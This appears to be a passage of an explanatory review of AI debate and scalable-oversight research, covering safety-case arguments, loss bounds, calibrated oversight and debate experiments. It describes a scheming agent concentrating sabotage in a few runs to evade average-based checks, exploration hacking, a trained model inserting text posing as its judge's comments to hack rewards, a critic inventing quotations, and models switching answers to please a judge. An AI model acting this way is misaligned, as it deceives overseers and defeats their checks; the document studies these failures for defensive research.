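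Separate debates also let debaters contradict themselves. Alice could win the debate about the coffee machine by saying that the owner can lease a payment system, then win a later debate for buying a payment system by saying that leasing is impossible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a technique called cross-examination, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the argument so far, asks it a direct question and brings the answer back into the debate. A contradiction then counts against the opponent. Researchers designed this for contradictions within one debate, but a judge who kept the answers could use them to catch contradictions across a series of debates.

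An AI judge's opinion of an action can change considerably depending on how much of the run it sees. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had a judge score 2,849 actions from 167 runs, about 17 actions per run. The judge first saw only what led up to each action, then also its immediate result, and finally the whole run. Compared with the first ranking, actions moved by an average of 1.95 places when the judge saw the immediate result and by 3.30 places when it saw the whole run. The later rankings were not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that knows the outcome can give an action credit for good luck. A developer who uses debate for training can wait until a run is over, so that debaters can cite what happened, but an owner who wants advice has to decide beforehand.

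Overspending is a mild example of a broader problem. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which reports experiments with AI agents facing impossible tasks, warns that a series of individually plausible actions may add up to serious misbehaviour without the agent ever deciding to break a rule. It recommends that evaluators reconstruct the whole sequence, including how the agent interpreted its evidence, instead of checking only how the run ended.

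### A safety case for a research assistant

Buhl and colleagues accept that debates about single actions will miss some errors, and try to show that these errors cannot add up to a disaster. Their safety case sketch imagines a slightly superhuman system that an AI company uses for its own research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The company runs two copies:

- The question-answering copy helps developers brainstorm, set priorities and design research. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations.
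- The agent copy works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and can use the computers there however it likes. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

Most of the sketch is about the agent. The question-answering copy needs a separate argument because it could do harm by persuading or misleading the staff. Another argument must rule out secret cooperation between the copies.

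The company trains the system with prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished when the sketch appeared and which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published. The case for safety then depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. The system remains about as accurate when the company uses it.
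4. The few remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

For the system to play well, both debaters must be close to an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument because he doesn't want people to know about it. The company would need evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

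To connect good play with correct answers, the sketch compares debate with a process that would take far too much computation to run. This process expands every argument and every reply, and asks a simulated human judge about each branch. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process has to be nearly always right. That requires judges without serious systematic errors, and conclusions that don't change when the probabilities behind them shift slightly.

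Accuracy in training doesn't guarantee accuracy afterwards. The company's tasks may differ from the training tasks, or the system may have behaved well only because it was in training. The company therefore runs a debate on each answer and action, and regularly retrains the system on the results for as long as the system is in use.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as it could. They argue that sabotaging the research, for example with a false paper that passes every check, would take more bad actions than the agent is likely to manage in one run. A checking model also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

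This calculation depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, an average of one per run, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If errors occur independently, this will happen about once in nine million runs. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and commit ten bad actions in the other. Its error rate would still be 0.1%, and its sabotage would succeed in a tenth of its runs. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could decide at random at the start of each run whether to attempt sabotage. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, which is harder to establish than a low average.

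Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They hope that work on the exploitable search problem will help with errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not rely on an honest opponent. Debate assumes that one of the two AI systems is truthful, which training is meant to achieve in the sketch. The rewinding method questions a single system instead. The checker saves a snapshot of the system, asks a question, then restores the snapshot before asking another, so the system cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first. Like the methods in *How to Avoid Debate*, this works only for robust calculations. In a test with images of digits, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, although the largest calculation used 67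 million. The chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion.

The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. An offline datacentre might prevent this, but an agent that has sent an email has left a record that restoring a snapshot can't remove.

### The low-stakes condition

Retraining can only correct a system's later decisions, so the company must be able to afford the mistakes that the system makes in the meantime. *Low stakes alignment* makes this precise. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The setting is low-stakes if ρk, the most the system can lose before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the goal is that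 over T decisions the system loses no more, compared with an aligned one, than an amount proportional to

ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision by the research agent can waste at most $100 of computing time, and retraining takes effect after 50 decisions. Then ρk is $5,000. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the limits are:

| Decisions | Limit on total loss | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $250,000 | $100 |
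| 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5 |

A loss limit of $250,000 over 2,500 decisions is uninformative, because if each decision can lose at most $100, the total can never exceed that amount anyway. The formula becomes informative only after k² decisions, so halving the delay k cuts the number of decisions needed to a quarter.

A real training objective is imperfect because debate will reward some wrong decisions. If ε′ is the share of wrong decisions, Buhl and colleagues add a term proportional to ρε′T. When ε′ is 0.1%, this term comes to 10 cents per decision, and longer training doesn't reduce it.

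The square root comes from a theorem about online learning that requires a convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks don't meet this requirement. Christiano expects them to behave similarly but has no proof. He also points out that the real value of a decision may not be clear for years, so training would have to rely on estimates.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world where every big change has to happen slowly, and warns that it could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. The three purchases are a small example. No single purchase could ruin the owner, but retraining would correct the overspending only if the judges looked at the total.

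### Decisions that cannot be undone

Now suppose the owner is considering a ten-year lease that she couldn't get out of and that would commit her to paying $400,000, more than she owns. This single decision puts everything she has at risk, so ρk cannot be small. Retraining the system after she signs might improve its advice about leases, but that wouldn't help her because she won't be signing another.

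A low error rate doesn't solve the problem either. An error rate of 0.1% would suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of bad advice about the lease only if the rate applied to this decision. An average over thousands of small decisions is weak evidence about a rare large one, and a system with a hidden aim would have reason to behave well until a large decision came up.

Buhl and colleagues agree that in a high-stakes setting they could no longer claim that the system stays accurate or that its errors are harmless. One idea is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. They expect this to help keep the system accurate, but not to make the remaining errors harmless. They hope the current method could let early, carefully contained systems do useful safety research in low-stakes settings before companies build more dangerous systems.

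### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls methods like debate "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the goal of these methods as making feedback on a single output as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. The definition therefore covers questions whose answer depends on what the judge would want after reflection. Debate is the paper's main example and the method the company planned to focus on most.

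The goal concerns one output at a time, so it doesn't solve the budget problem. For long sequences of actions, the paper discusses giving feedback on every step instead of a single reward at the end. This helps the system learn which steps were good, but the judge still needs to know how each step affects the others.

Debating every action of a powerful system would also cost too much. The paper proposes that AI judges that are cheaper to run screen the actions and pass the doubtful ones to more expensive checks. A cheaper judge might deliberately let bad actions through, but it would have to do so consistently, because flagging even half of them would probably be enough to train the behaviour away or expose it. This is reassuring when an agent repeatedly wastes $100, but much less so when it could do serious harm with a single action, such as signing the lease.

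When the approach appeared, a critic objected that it assumes what it is supposed to achieve, because a debater would need the goal of finding the truth. The authors' side replied that debaters only need to want to win, and that the designers try to build a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. They acknowledged that the theorems assume sufficiently capable models and often show only that honesty is one winning strategy, not the only one. They also accepted that training may not reach the equilibrium and that the judge must want the truth.

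The critic also asked whether people would have to keep stopping an agent to hold debates. The reply was that debates can take place after the agent has acted, and that in deployment they would serve as an audit. Debaters may be particularly useful in an audit because they can examine records that the judge has not seen. Experiments reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that debate helped judges who had less information than the debaters, but gave little benefit to judges who had the same information. However, an audit comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

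### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach to agents that act many times, with no debate at all. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. The list always includes a safe fallback a₀, such as doing nothing. Weaker AI overseers also score every action, and the penalty for action a is the total difference between their scores for it and for the fallback:

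Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), so a larger λ makes it more cautious. Because the penalty counts differences in both directions, an action that the overseers consider much better than doing nothing incurs the same penalty as one they consider equally far below it.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by

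η(ℓ − α),

where α is the target for the average loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.3 and α is 5%, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The system therefore needs 19 harmless actions to return to its earlier level of caution.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the fallback. If these are 0 and 2 and η is 0.1, the second term adds 21 percentage points after 100 actions but only 2.1 after 1,000. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces. It does require that the fallback is harmless and that the system sees the loss after each action, although a delay of up to D actions adds only D/n to the limit.

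The main experiment used 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the experimenters secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each solution alongside four random files from the project.

| Method | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
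|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Meeting the target shows that the calibration works, but is little evidence that the reviewers could recognise the flaws, because the system can always meet its target by using the fallback more often. Picking one in 11 problems at random, using the most thorough solution for those and the least thorough for the rest, would also produce about 5% flawed solutions and solve about 13.5% of the problems. The reviewers' scores therefore added less than one percentage point to the share of problems solved at that target.

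The method did better in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a 15% target, the agent averaged 12.7% avoidable ethical violations over 100 steps, compared with 21.5% without oversight. Its average reward was about the same, at 55.5 with oversight and 54.0 without.

Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average, so the owner's lease is as much of a problem for it as for the safety case. The method also needs someone to measure the harm after each action, but debate is used because people may not recognise harm without help. Debates held after each action could supply the measurement. If the judge's errors were random and averaged out to zero, the guarantee would still hold with a small extra term. But if the judge consistently overlooked one kind of harm, such as purchases that are each reasonable but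 together unaffordable, the measured loss could stay at 5% while the real loss was much higher.

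## Experiments on questions with a known answer

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers and measure how often the judge answers correctly. Debate has improved judges' accuracy by showing them evidence they could not otherwise see, pointing out errors they could then check, and correcting false beliefs they already held. It might help the shop owner in each of these ways, but each applies to only part of her decision.

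### Evidence hidden from the judge

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Kenton and colleagues recount that in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a science-fiction story to read and hid it from the judge. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence, which an opponent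 could have quoted in a debate.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters. Judges then scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 quoted little and defended wrong answers badly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one:

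| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The proposal for debate predicts this, since a more skilful opponent is better at exposing a lie.

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues made it clearer how much these results depended on the hidden story. They tested AI judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the evidence. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything that the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate had a clear benefit over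 a judge answering alone only when there was a hidden article, and judges that could read the article themselves did better than those that relied on the debate.

Practical choices also often depend on evidence that the person deciding has not read. The owner may not have read the whole lease for the second branch, or the records of what the competitor did when other shops opened nearby. A debater who can quote these documents should help her for the same reason that debaters helped judges who had not read the story.

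However, the experimenters chose questions that the story could settle. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Michael and colleagues also selected questions on which careful readers agreed, though their debaters still rated about 10% of them as completely arguable. Neither group would have selected a question like whether to open the second branch, because two people could read every document about it and still disagree.

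### When the debater chooses its answer

In the experiments described so far, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for the answer it chooses.

Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a model on these verdicts would risk strengthening the model's existing mistakes. In open debate, judges followed the first debater's choice less often, doing slightly worse when that choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

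The value of this trade depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose that hearing an opponent makes the owner reject 5 more of every 100 good recommendations and 30 more of every 100 bad ones. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, then over 100 recommendations she wrongly rejects 4 more and rightly rejects 6 more, so the opponent helps. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, she wrongly rejects 4.5 more and rightly rejects only 3 more, so the opponent does harm. To tell which case she is in, she needs to know how often the adviser has been right. That can be measured on test questions because they have an answer key, which decisions about new branches lack.

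The tests also make rejection look more useful than it would be in practice. When there are only two answers, rejecting the wrong one identifies the right one, but an owner who rejects a bad plan still has to find a good one.

### Errors that the judge can check

Even when the judge can see the whole problem, a debater can help by showing where to look. Elasky and colleagues tested this using proposer-critic debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The critic was a copy of the proposer, and the judge was a weaker model. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

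The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had done its own checking:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
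|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

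Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and if the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful critic-judge pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, the results from five pairs cannot show how much each one matters.

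*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which the critic changed the verdict. The problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The proposer's program refused a request only if s was less than n, so it would accept n = 3 and s = 3, although the smallest possible sum there is 5. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the lower bound and gave a failing case, the judge worked through both and rejected it.

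In another case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which it credited the program with a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Some objections to a plan are as easy to check as the one about the tree. If Bob says the three purchases for the branch cost $11,000 in total, the owner can add up the prices. If he says the shop needs a licence it doesn't have, she can look that up. But if he says the competitor will cut its prices next spring, she can't check that and can only decide how far to trust him. The unsuccessful judges did the same even with objections they could have checked.

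Refuting an argument for a plan also doesn't refute the plan. Elasky and colleagues ran into a similar problem in pilot debates about mathematics, where models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could expose a faulty step without showing that the answer was wrong. Similarly, Alice may have a poor argument for opening the branch and still be right that the owner should open it. The researchers have not tested whether their results carry over to plans.

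### Training on the verdicts

The results above come from models that were not trained on a judge's verdicts, although such training is the main purpose of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses an AI judge's opinion as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

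The model being trained was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the simplest condition, Alice wrote a solution and the judge assessed it. In the debate condition, Bob, played by the same model, criticised the solution before the judge decided. For comparison, the team also trained a model with the answer key as the reward. The highest accuracy that each method reached on held-out problems was:

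| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 45% is the share of the gap between the first and last rows that debate recovered. Training on the answer key beat training on the judge's opinion alone by 4.7 percentage points, and debate recovered 2.1 of them.

After the peak, Alice's accuracy without Bob declined with further training while the judge's ratings kept rising. She had learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and about 90% of her answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more for practical choices than the peak itself, because a developer training a model to recommend plans would have no answer key to show when to stop.

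The debates themselves were less impressive. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because conceding lost him the reward. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers set no limit on the length of his criticism, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues report that in similar work by Wells and colleagues, Alice's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

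When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations. Giving Alice a rebuttal kept this weaker judge more accurate for longer, although it had not helped the standard judge.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie in training, as long as his attacks lead Alice to write better solutions. They reason that users would receive only Alice's first answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to an owner who listens to the debate herself, because she would hear Bob's lies.

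Training a model to recommend plans would lack some of the conditions that made this training work. The judge could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems unaided, so it could often check whether a step that Bob questioned was sound. Quibbles about wording rarely won Bob a majority of the judge's votes, but they might succeed more often against a plan, since few people state exactly what they want from one. The researchers could also confirm that the word limits worked by comparing Alice's answers with the answer key. A developer working on plans would have no key, so they could see how often Bob won but not how often he should have won. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge in place of the key, but this would show only whether Alice's plans satisfied that judge.

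The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction both with and without Bob. This is encouraging, but wrong answers in mathematics tend to lose, so training on verdicts discourages them. If Alice could pursue an aim by choosing among equally acceptable plans, doing so would not make her lose more often, and the same training would not discourage it.

### Beliefs that the judge already holds

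The judges of the science-fiction stories had no opinion about the answer before the debate, but the shop owner may already be quite sure that nobody in her town shops on Sundays. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how judges with strong views respond to debates about facts. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, with relevant sources to cite.

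Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both the mainstream group and the sceptics. The paper's more striking figures, 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

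In the mainstream group, debate did better than consultancy, which uses a single adviser, because judges gave up right answers less often. They changed from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They changed from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions under both methods.

A single consultant could move human judges toward the truth or away from it. Judges who were initially wrong ended up right 74.7% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who were initially right stayed right only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood.

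Rahman and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges, using claims about climate as well as COVID-19. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew those backgrounds. Ordinary GPT-4o judges reached 69.8%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief that made the false claim more plausible, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. The study collected decisions from 507 people across five experiments.

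Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is large, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than 8 points above it. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for those who were at least 85% confident, though only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident.

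AI judges had less to learn because they already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed the judges to hold false general beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5%, but only to 20.2%.

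The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The COVID-19 results fit this explanation, since those debaters could cite sources and relied mainly on conflicting evidence. Some of the judges' apparent corrections of belief may therefore have happened because debate showed them evidence they had not seen.

A debate could correct the owner's belief about Sunday shopping in the same way, for example if Alice quoted the sales figures of nearby shops. It could not correct the owner's preference for keeping Sundays free, which isn't false. The researchers could count a change of mind as a correction only because they knew which claim was true.

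### Experts who try to agree

The strongest experimental challenge to the adversarial format comes from *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. The researchers took difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific, and kept 620 cases in which two expert models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each expert defended its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative method, either expert could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer. Its average accuracy was:

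| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate reports | 57.0% |
| The collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

On each question, one of the two experts was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore helped the judges mainly by narrowing the choice to two answers, and did little to help them choose between the two. Judges did better with two separate reports, so the exchange of arguments seems to have lowered their accuracy.

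This result applies mainly to very weak judges. With stronger judges and one of the pairs of experts, debate beat collaboration by about 3 points. Elasky and colleagues likewise found no benefit for judges that did little checking of their own. An owner who can follow the arguments may therefore gain more from a debate than these judges did.

The judge also contributes little in the collaborative method. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their conclusion in 605 of 607 cases, so the accuracy of the result depends mostly on the experts. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the collaborative method, but someone without an answer key might not know which expert was better. The researchers assume that neither expert is trying to deceive anyone, whereas debate is meant to work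 even if one of them is.

Collaboration could help with a plan when the experts disagree because one of them has made a mistake. If Alice has left the rent out of her estimate, Bob can point this out and she can correct it, without either of them having to lose. But the experts' agreement was useful in the experiment because it often matched the answer key. If they agree that the owner should open on Sundays, there is no answer key to check their advice against.

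### What the answer key settles in advance

An owner who has read the lease, checked the sums and looked at her neighbours' sales figures still has to decide whether $12,000 a year is worth having two employees work on Sundays. Experiments on questions with a known answer leave out this part of the decision by design.

Michael and colleagues noticed that, even in debates about stories, an ambiguous question left judges guessing which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The debate then turned into an argument about what the writer intended. When a person asks for advice, there is no answer key, and a good answer depends on her situation, goals and values. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may need to question her before they commit to an answer, but warn that the debaters could also manipulate her into framing the question in a way that harms her interests.

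*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, questions whether an AI system that reliably answers factual questions could also tell people what they should do. The speaker says that nobody knows how to supply the training signal for such answers. A judge who checks facts cannot detect when what a person asks for differs from what she wants, or when what she thinks she wants differs from what she would want after reflection.

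The talk proposes an experiment in which a person states what she wants, reflects on it with the help of an AI system, and then states it again. The reflection succeeds if she looks back and thinks the new statement is better. The speaker concedes that a skilful manipulator could produce the same reaction, so researchers would also have to work out when people are likely to believe mistakenly that their views have improved.

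## Experiments on moral, political and practical choices

When there is no answer key, experimenters can measure what a person later thinks of her own decision, how often each side wins, how many judges change their minds, whether the verdict stays the same when the order or wording changes, whether judges agree, and how the chosen option turns out. These measures are better for detecting faults in a debate than for showing that it led to a good choice.

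### Measuring a debate without an answer key

Suppose 100 shop owners hear the same debate about Sunday opening, and 60 of them side with Alice, who argues for opening, over Bob, who argues against it. Alice may have argued better than Bob, or opening may be the easier side to defend. If the debaters swap sides and 60 owners still favour opening, the advantage comes from the option rather than from Alice's skill. But the swap doesn't show whether opening is the better choice.

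If only 40 of the owners had favoured opening beforehand, the debate changed the minds of at least 20. They may have learned something useful about their neighbours' sales, or the debate may have weakened their concern for their employees. A debate that changes nobody's mind can also be worth having, since it may give an owner better reasons for the view she already held.

Stability tests check whether a verdict changes when it shouldn't, such as when the order of the speeches is reversed. If it does change, something is wrong. Passing the test proves much less, because a judge who ignores the debate altogether will always pass. Agreement between judges is also ambiguous, since judges may agree because they shared an opinion from the start, or disagree because they have different values, even if all of them are judging well.

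An experimenter can also ask the owner a year later whether she regrets her choice. By then she knows what working Sundays is like, but she doesn't know how the year would have gone if she had stayed closed. If the debate changed what she cares about, that change may be why she has no regrets.

Outcomes are the best evidence when people agree on what counts as success. One branch's outcome says very little about whether debate helps, but an experimenter could randomly assign owners to decide with or without a debate and compare the share of shops that were profitable two years later. If debate raised that share from 50% to 60%, the experimenter would need nearly 400 owners per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result still would not settle the Sunday question, because profit doesn't measure the effect on employees' children.

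### Debates about moral dilemmas

Carro and colleagues relied mainly on win rates when they held debates on subjective questions. They began with 300 questions: 200 from a collection of moral choices, 50 from dilemmas in cognitive science research, and 50 on contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

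To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. This filtering makes it more reasonable to say that a model has a belief, but probably removed many of the hardest choices. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas. One asks whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go despite clear evidence of guilt. Another asks whether a web developer should disable all privacy settings on a social media platform to make money from the data.

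Every pair of models debated each question twice in each of two formats, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In 1,740 debates, both sides wrote each turn simultaneously, and in another 1,740 they wrote one after the other. The researchers also held 1,160 consultancies.

Before each turn-taking debate or consultancy, one model chose which side to defend. It first read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own belief. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution would read that its judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched from their earlier answer to the one the judge would prefer. They rarely switched without a description, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more readily in consultancy, and the two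 OpenAI models in debate.

The descriptions were fictitious. The real judge was told to be objective and never played the person described, so the result shows that models try to suit the judge, but not that doing so helps them win. If a shop owner mentions that she is proud of her shop's growth, Alice may argue for Sunday opening. The owner will still hear the case for staying closed if the rules make Bob take the opposite side, but she may not if Bob can also choose his side.

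The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues gave them Elo ratings, which measure strength from wins and losses. In the simultaneous debates, o3 was the strongest, winning 61% of its debates against Claude, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini. The researchers then rated each model as two players, one arguing for its belief and the other against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their belief. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

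The judge's own opinions could explain the same result. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question in the simultaneous debates, and on average it chose the same answer in 84.5% of them, whichever model was defending it. If it preferred that answer from the start and the debaters believed it too, a debater would win 84.5% of the time when arguing for its belief and 15.5% when arguing against it, even if sincerity had no effect on its arguments. Language models learn from similar text, so they may well share many opinions. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure them.

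A separate comparison makes sincerity an even less likely cause. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. It tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001). So the arguments that won more debates tended to get the lower ratings. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. It is also possible that the models disbelieved the side that was harder to defend, which would need more evidence and examples.

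These results neither confirm nor refute the idea that debate leads to good choices. A contest that favours the models' moral beliefs is helpful if those beliefs are sound and harmful if they aren't, but the win rates would be the same either way. The researchers also didn't record what the judge would have decided without a debate, and they didn't train the models on the judge's verdicts, so the experiment cannot show what debaters would learn from winning.

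### Speaking order and style

When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured whichever spoke second. Each pair of models held 290 such debates. If order made no difference to the judge, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win more than 160 only about 3% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than chance could explain. Speaking second is an advantage because the second speaker can answer everything the opponent has said, and the opponent can't answer its final speech.

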